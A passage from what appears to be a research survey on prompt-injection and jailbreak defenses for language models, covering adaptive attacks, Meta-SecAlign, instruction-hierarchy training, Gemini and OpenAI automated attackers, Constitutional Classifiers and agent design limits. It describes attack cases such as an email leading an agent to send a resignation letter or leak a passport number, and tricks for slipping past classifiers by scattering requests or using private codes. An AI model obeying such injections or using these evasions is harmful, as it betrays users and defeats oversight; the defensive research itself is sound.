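Later work has mostly confirmed the result. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared static and adaptive attacks on seven defenses, including PIGuard and a version of Prompt Guard. It found that a defense chosen because it did well against static attacks can fail once an attacker targets it. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could make 150 queries, but only 66% at the largest query limit.

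Some developers now make narrower claims about their defenses. *RAISED* (2026) claims robustness only to static attacks for its defense. An automated adaptive attack also failed against it in most cases, because the attack never found a partial success to build on. The paper does not treat this as evidence of robustness, since a stronger attack might have worked.

*MINE* (2026) describes a defense that removes suspicious passages from a document and leaves the rest for the model to use. Its developers designed an attack with full knowledge of the method, and it succeeded 4.8% of the time on one set of documents and 23.2% on another. Most of the twelve earlier defenses did much worse. But outsiders who keep adjusting their attacks may find one that works better than the developers' own.

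The clearest success so far came from a defense that checks the model's output instead of trying to recognize attacks. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets from protected models and learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary program code, which checked each response before the user saw it, prevented any leaks in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter needs no attack data, but it suits cases where the developer can specify in advance what must not leak. A filter that recognizes a harmful payment or a misleading summary would be harder to write.

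Other defenses restrict what an agent may do, or keep outside text away from the part of the system that plans its actions. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that good results in static tests don't show that these defenses are stronger. It sets out a test in which the attacker knows the defense's rules and researchers also measure how much useful work the agent can still do.

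## Training the model itself on open and on private attack data

Besides adding a detector, developers can train the model itself to ignore injected instructions, which may protect it when the detector misses one. Some developers publish the attack data they train on, while the largest AI companies keep most of theirs private. If published attack data mainly helps attackers, models trained on private data should hold up better when attackers adapt.

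### Teaching a model to prefer the user's instruction

*SecAlign* (2024) described a way to train models to prefer answering the user's instruction over an injected one, and cautioned that this would not be enough alone. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) fixed a serious flaw in the method and released their code and trained models.

The agent must first label each piece of text as a system message, a user message or outside data. To make a training example, the researchers took two entries from a public collection of ordinary instructions and pasted one into the other's data. In one example, the user asks for a recipe for a named dish, and the data contains the word "omelette" followed by a question about the origins of yoga. The original model answers each request separately, which supplies a good response (the recipe) and a bad one (the yoga answer). Training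 then minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{good}\mid x)}{\pi_{0}(y_{good}\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{bad}\mid x)}{\pi_{0}(y_{bad}\mid x)}\right)$$

where *x* is the prompt with the injection, π gives the probabilities from the model in training, π₀ gives those from the original model, σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. The loss falls as the recipe becomes more likely than it was at the start and the yoga answer less likely.

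This training doesn't need an attack dataset. Most of the injections are ordinary instructions in the wrong place, and the rest add a fake reply before the new instruction.

The flaw in the original method was that it always put the injection at the end, so models learned to ignore whichever instruction came last. In the AgentDojo tests, that was often the user's own request, and the model returned nothing. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters completed 59.8% of AgentDojo's tasks before this training and 6.2% afterwards. Chen and colleagues put about half of the injections at the beginning instead. With their other improvements in place, this one change raised the completion rate from 15.5% to 84.5%. (The gain over the undefended model is peculiar to this Llama. Three other models lost one or two percentage points.)

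The table shows how often attacks succeeded against the Llama model:

| Test | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | 53.8% | 0.5% |
| AgentDojo | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| SEP | 99.7% | 4.0% |
| AlpacaFarm, fixed attacks | 95.7% | 0.5% |
| AlpacaFarm, attacks adapted to each model | 98.1% | 47.1% |

The training data contained none of the test attacks and no agent tasks, so the defense generalized well to unfamiliar static attacks. Training lowered the model's score by at most 2.7 percentage points on any of eight tests of ordinary ability. The trained model was also better at handling harmless text that looks like an instruction. When asked to paraphrase commands without obeying them, it succeeded 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the original model.

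Adaptive attacks did much better. The one in the last row uses the model's weights, which anyone can download, to search for a string of characters that makes an injection work. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that later attacks also beat their model, including the search attacks from the test of twelve defenses and attacks written by models trained to do so. Some of the same researchers helped develop an attack that hid its instructions in images, and it worked on a version of Meta-SecAlign built from a Qwen model.

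### Training a model to rank its instructions

Meta-SecAlign separates instructions from data. OpenAI's "instruction hierarchy" ranks all sources of instructions, with system messages first, then the application's developer, then the user, and finally text returned by tools. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define it by working down the ranking:

$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1}\cap C_i & \text{if any response satisfies both} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

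*B* is the set of responses still allowed, and *C* is the set that would satisfy the next source. If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, no response can satisfy both, so the model should ignore the user's request. A request to answer in French is compatible with the ban, so the model should follow it.

Each task in the public IH-Challenge dataset has a high-ranking instruction, an empty slot for a lower-ranking message, and a short program that checks the response. The tasks are deliberately easy, such as including a certain word or withholding a password. During training, an attacker model without safety guardrails fills the slot. It tries a message on the current version of the model being trained, gets the result of the check, and revises the message until it runs out of tries. The attacks therefore become harder to resist as the model being trained improves.

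OpenAI trained its GPT-5-Mini model this way. Across 16 tests, the average share of prompts it handled correctly rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. On Tensor Trust's attacks, with the defense in the developer's message, the share rose from 76% to 91%. It rose from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's own set of fixed prompt injections, but only from 88% to 91% on a public security benchmark. However, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model on ordinary chat fell from 71% to 66%.

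Some training tasks penalize needless refusals, such as refusing to reveal a password that the model was told isn't secret. When trained without these tasks, the model resisted slightly more attacks, but its score for helpfulness in safety tests fell from 77% to 61%. WildJailbreak had already shown that training data needs harmless prompts that resemble attacks.

Guo and colleagues also hired 127 people across the United States to attack the models, with a bounty of usually $510 to share among those who beat each combination of model and task type:

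| Model | Average attempts per task | Tasks broken | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 33 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| After training | 52 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| After training, with a second check on responses | 43 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

The attackers could refine their attempts, so this is better evidence than a fixed test. But the tasks were of the same types as those in training, so the result doesn't show how well the model would resist the same attackers in a new setting.

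The dataset can also be used to train attackers. Guo and colleagues trained an attacker model against the finished defense, rewarding it whenever the checking program found a violation. Its success rate started low and climbed throughout training, though more slowly when a second check protected the target model. A public set of exercises like this contains little that an attacker can copy, but someone with a capable model and access to the target could use it to train an attacker model.

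Other researchers are building training sets that rely even less on attackers. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) pairs two text-processing instructions and runs ordinary code to produce both the right and the wrong response.

### Gemini's cycle of attack and retraining

Google DeepMind keeps its attack data private. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company attacked one version of its Gemini model and trained the next on the results.

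In a typical test, a user who has mentioned a passport number asks Gemini to summarize an email. An attacker wrote the email to make Gemini send the number to an outside address. Three programs searched for attack text that would work in many different conversations. TAP, which needed the fewest tries, had a language model propose attacks, kept those that came closest to causing the desired action, and refined them. Producing a very effective attack on the undefended Gemini 2.0 cost less than $10.

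The researchers had another program expand the successful attacks into thousands of variations. For each one, they generated a response that completed the user's task and ignored the attack, and then trained Gemini 2.5 on these pairs. They used the email tool in training but left out the calendar tool, to see whether the lesson would carry over. Then they ran the attack programs again on the new model. These are the success rates of the best attack each program found:

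| Attack program | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The training worked best against beam search, which adds random-looking characters, and worst against TAP, which writes ordinary language. With the calendar tool, TAP needed 2,160 queries to find an attack that worked almost every time.

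A static test alone would have made the new model look much more secure. The researchers also tried 1,799 prompts containing attacks they had designed for Gemini 2.0, using five tools that were not in the training data. These attacks succeeded 92% of the time on the old model and 18% of the time on the new one.

A warning not to reveal private information, placed after the outside text, reduced TAP's success with the calendar tool from 94.6% to 6.2%. The same warning had held TAP to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, so most of the protection came from the warning, not the training. The drawback is that users sometimes want an assistant to share private information with someone they trust.

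Gemini 2.5 remained level with other leading models on a public chat leaderboard, so the training seems to have done little harm to its ordinary abilities. But the two versions of Gemini differed in many other ways, so comparing them can't show how much of the change came from the attack data.

### OpenAI's automated attackers

OpenAI runs a similar cycle for the agent in its Atlas browser, which can click, type and send messages for the user. The company used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack this agent, rewarding it for successful attempts (*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, 2025). The attacker tries an injection in a simulator, reads a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, and revises the injection before submitting it.

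In one attack it found, an email told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the letter. OpenAI used attacks like this to train a new version of the agent, which it released to all users. It also adds techniques it sees outsiders using, much as mail providers learn from their users' reports.

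OpenAI expects its own attacker to find weaknesses before outsiders do, helped by the fact that outsiders can't see the agent's full reasoning. The announcement gives no success rates from before or after the update, so it can't show how well this worked.

OpenAI provided more evidence in July 2026, when it announced a stronger attacker called GPT-Red. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) argue in *GPT-Red* that collections of attacks from people, simple programs or real incidents are too small, so models overfit to the patterns in them. They trained the attacker together with a varied group of defending models, so each side kept facing a stronger opponent. The defenders earned a reward only if they both resisted the attack and completed the user's task, which discouraged them from refusing everything. The training used compute on the scale of OpenAI's largest runs of this type.

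GPT-Red's ability to attack carried over to unfamiliar targets. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the model beat GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios on a copy of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, compared with 13% for human attackers. The model also practiced on a simulation of a vending machine run by an AI agent, then attacked the real one in OpenAI's office. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancel another customer's order.

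OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The main version, Sol, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. One type of attack that imitates the model's own reasoning worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on Sol. OpenAI found no loss of ordinary ability and says the model did not refuse more legitimate requests.

The 0.05% figure should be interpreted cautiously because the same attacker supplied both the training data and the test, as in WildJailbreak's best results. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal to stop attackers from using it, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

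### Classifiers trained from written rules

Anthropic used synthetic data for a different defense, Constitutional Classifiers, which check the model's inputs and outputs without changing the model itself. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues started with written rules about allowed and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, the rules permitted explanations of high-school chemistry and forbade help with purifying restricted chemicals.

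A language model without safety training wrote requests and responses to fit each rule. Other programs translated and paraphrased these examples and added known jailbreak techniques. The company could therefore produce many examples on a new subject by changing the rules, without waiting for attackers. It published the rules but withheld some details of the system.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version, and about 183 actively took part. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, and could earn up to $15,000. Nobody found one in an estimated 4,720 hours, although Anthropic had told them how the system was built. But this version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product.

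The researchers then built a more practical version and tested it with automated jailbreaks, including some types missing from its training data. The jailbreak success rate fell from 86% to under 5%. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7% more computing. These increases are acceptable, but the impressive human test result came from the earlier version.

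Further testing found two weaknesses. Attackers could scatter a forbidden request through harmless text, such as a computer program, and have the model reassemble it. They could also have the model answer in a private code that looked harmless when read without the question. Such tricks make the model less useful to the attacker. Two of them reduced a Claude model's score on difficult science questions from 74% to 32% and 49%.

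In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) responded with a classifier that reads each response together with the question. This took more compute, so they added a lightweight check to decide which conversations needed closer attention. In the final version, that check is a weighted sum of the model's internal signals, which takes almost no compute. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier.

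They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got substantial answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions:

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Relative computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Reads question and response together | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
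| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The reduction in cost is large and convincing, but the improvement in security is less certain because 198,000 attempts at the previous generation's rate would have produced only three or four vulnerabilities. Cunningham and colleagues also contrast the final refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but the previous generation's refusal rate in their own comparison was only 0.073%.

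Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version without finding a universal jailbreak. They had not found one for the two-stage version either, but experts outside the bounty program did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A bounty program can therefore miss jailbreaks that a better-equipped attacker would find.

### Prompt-injection rates in 2026

The documents that companies publish with new models, called system cards, often include success rates for prompt injection. The rates vary greatly with the setting and the number of tries:

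| Model | Test | Tries | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | Gray Swan's strong attacks | 1 | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | Gray Swan's strong attacks | 100 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Controlling a screen, safeguards on | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Browser, safeguards off | 1 | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Browser, safeguards on | 1 | 0.5% |
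| GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) | OpenAI's indirect injections | 1 | 3.77% |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. VentureBeat reported the Opus 4.6 figures and, in a later article, the Opus 4.8 figures. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the figure for Sol and notes that this figure doesn't measure the chance of a breach in real use.

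A low success rate for one try can hide a much higher rate over many tries. If each try against Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 tries would succeed 99% of the time. The actual figure was 63%, which is still far above 4.7% but suggests that some scenarios are much harder to break than others. Results also depend on the setting. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 tries in a restricted coding test, while the screen-control test usually ended in a breach. A single number for a model is therefore a poor guide to the security of a particular product.

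In OpenAI's tests, indirect injections still had a success rate against Sol about 75 times that of direct ones. Newer models appear to have improved further. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 had the best result to date on an outside prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan, and OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more resistant to jailbreaks than Sol.

### Limiting what an injection can do

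A developer can also assume that some injections will succeed, and work to limit the damage. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommended this in December 2025, according to Tech Digest, because it thought such attacks might never be fully preventable.

Fortune (2025) describes two such limits in Atlas. In logged-out mode, the agent works without access to the user's accounts, so an injection can't use them. In Watch Mode, the user watches what the agent does on sensitive sites. Atlas also asks for confirmation before it sends an email or makes a purchase, so the user could have stopped the resignation letter. These limits make the agent less convenient, and confirmation helps only if the user reads the request.

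A stricter design separates planning from outside text. One model receives only the user's request and writes a plan. Another reads the outside text but can't use tools, and returns only the information the plan requires. Suppose a user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment. The plan would be to open the file, find the new amount and change the payment. An injection in the notice could not add a step that emails the user's bank records to a stranger, because the agent finalized its plan before reading the file.

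The injection could still supply a false amount, so the agent would also need a spending limit or a confirmation. The design suits tasks the agent can plan in advance. It would work poorly for a request to do whatever the latest email asks, because the plan depends on the email.

Like SPF and DKIM in email, these protections don't have to recognize an attack, so developers need attack examples only to test them. Publishing the rules should help attackers relatively little, as long as the rules have no gaps.

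### Secrecy, fresh data, volume or design

The private defenses don't look consistently better on fixed tests. Chen and colleagues found that attacks in AgentDojo succeeded 1.9% of the time against the openly trained Meta-SecAlign, 0.2% against GPT-5 and 2.3% against Gemini 3 Pro. In the SEP test, the rates were 4.0% for Meta-SecAlign, 52.6% for GPT-5 and 74.6% for Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers warn that the results are not directly comparable, because the commercial models are much more capable and have undisclosed defenses.

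Keeping training data secret did not protect Gemini 2.5 from TAP, which only needed to query the model. Keeping the weights secret probably matters more, because attackers then can't run the kind of search that broke Meta-SecAlign nearly half the time, and they have to use a service where the company can monitor them and limit their attempts.

Fresh attacks seem important, because Gemini 2.5 resisted old attacks much better than new ones. IH-Challenge and GPT-Red both generate attacks against models as they train. However, both methods produce far more attacks than people could write, so training on fresher attacks usually also means training on more of them.

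Anthropic tested the effect of data volume more directly by training classifiers on different amounts of the same synthetic data. The classifiers got better at catching jailbreaks with more data and with more ways of rewriting the examples. But the lightweight check in the final system stopped improving after about a quarter of the available examples.

Some of the best-controlled comparisons test changes in design. Changing where injections appear in Meta-SecAlign's training examples restored the model's usefulness without adding data. Anthropic found fewer vulnerabilities after it gave an existing type of classifier the question and response together, although the numbers were small and the two systems protected different models. Opus 4.8's safeguards cut the success rate of browser attacks from 31.5% to 0.5% on the same model, but they may depend on private attack data.

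A company could separate these causes by training copies of one model on equal amounts of public and private attacks, old and new, and having the same attackers test every copy. Outsiders can't run that experiment without the private data.
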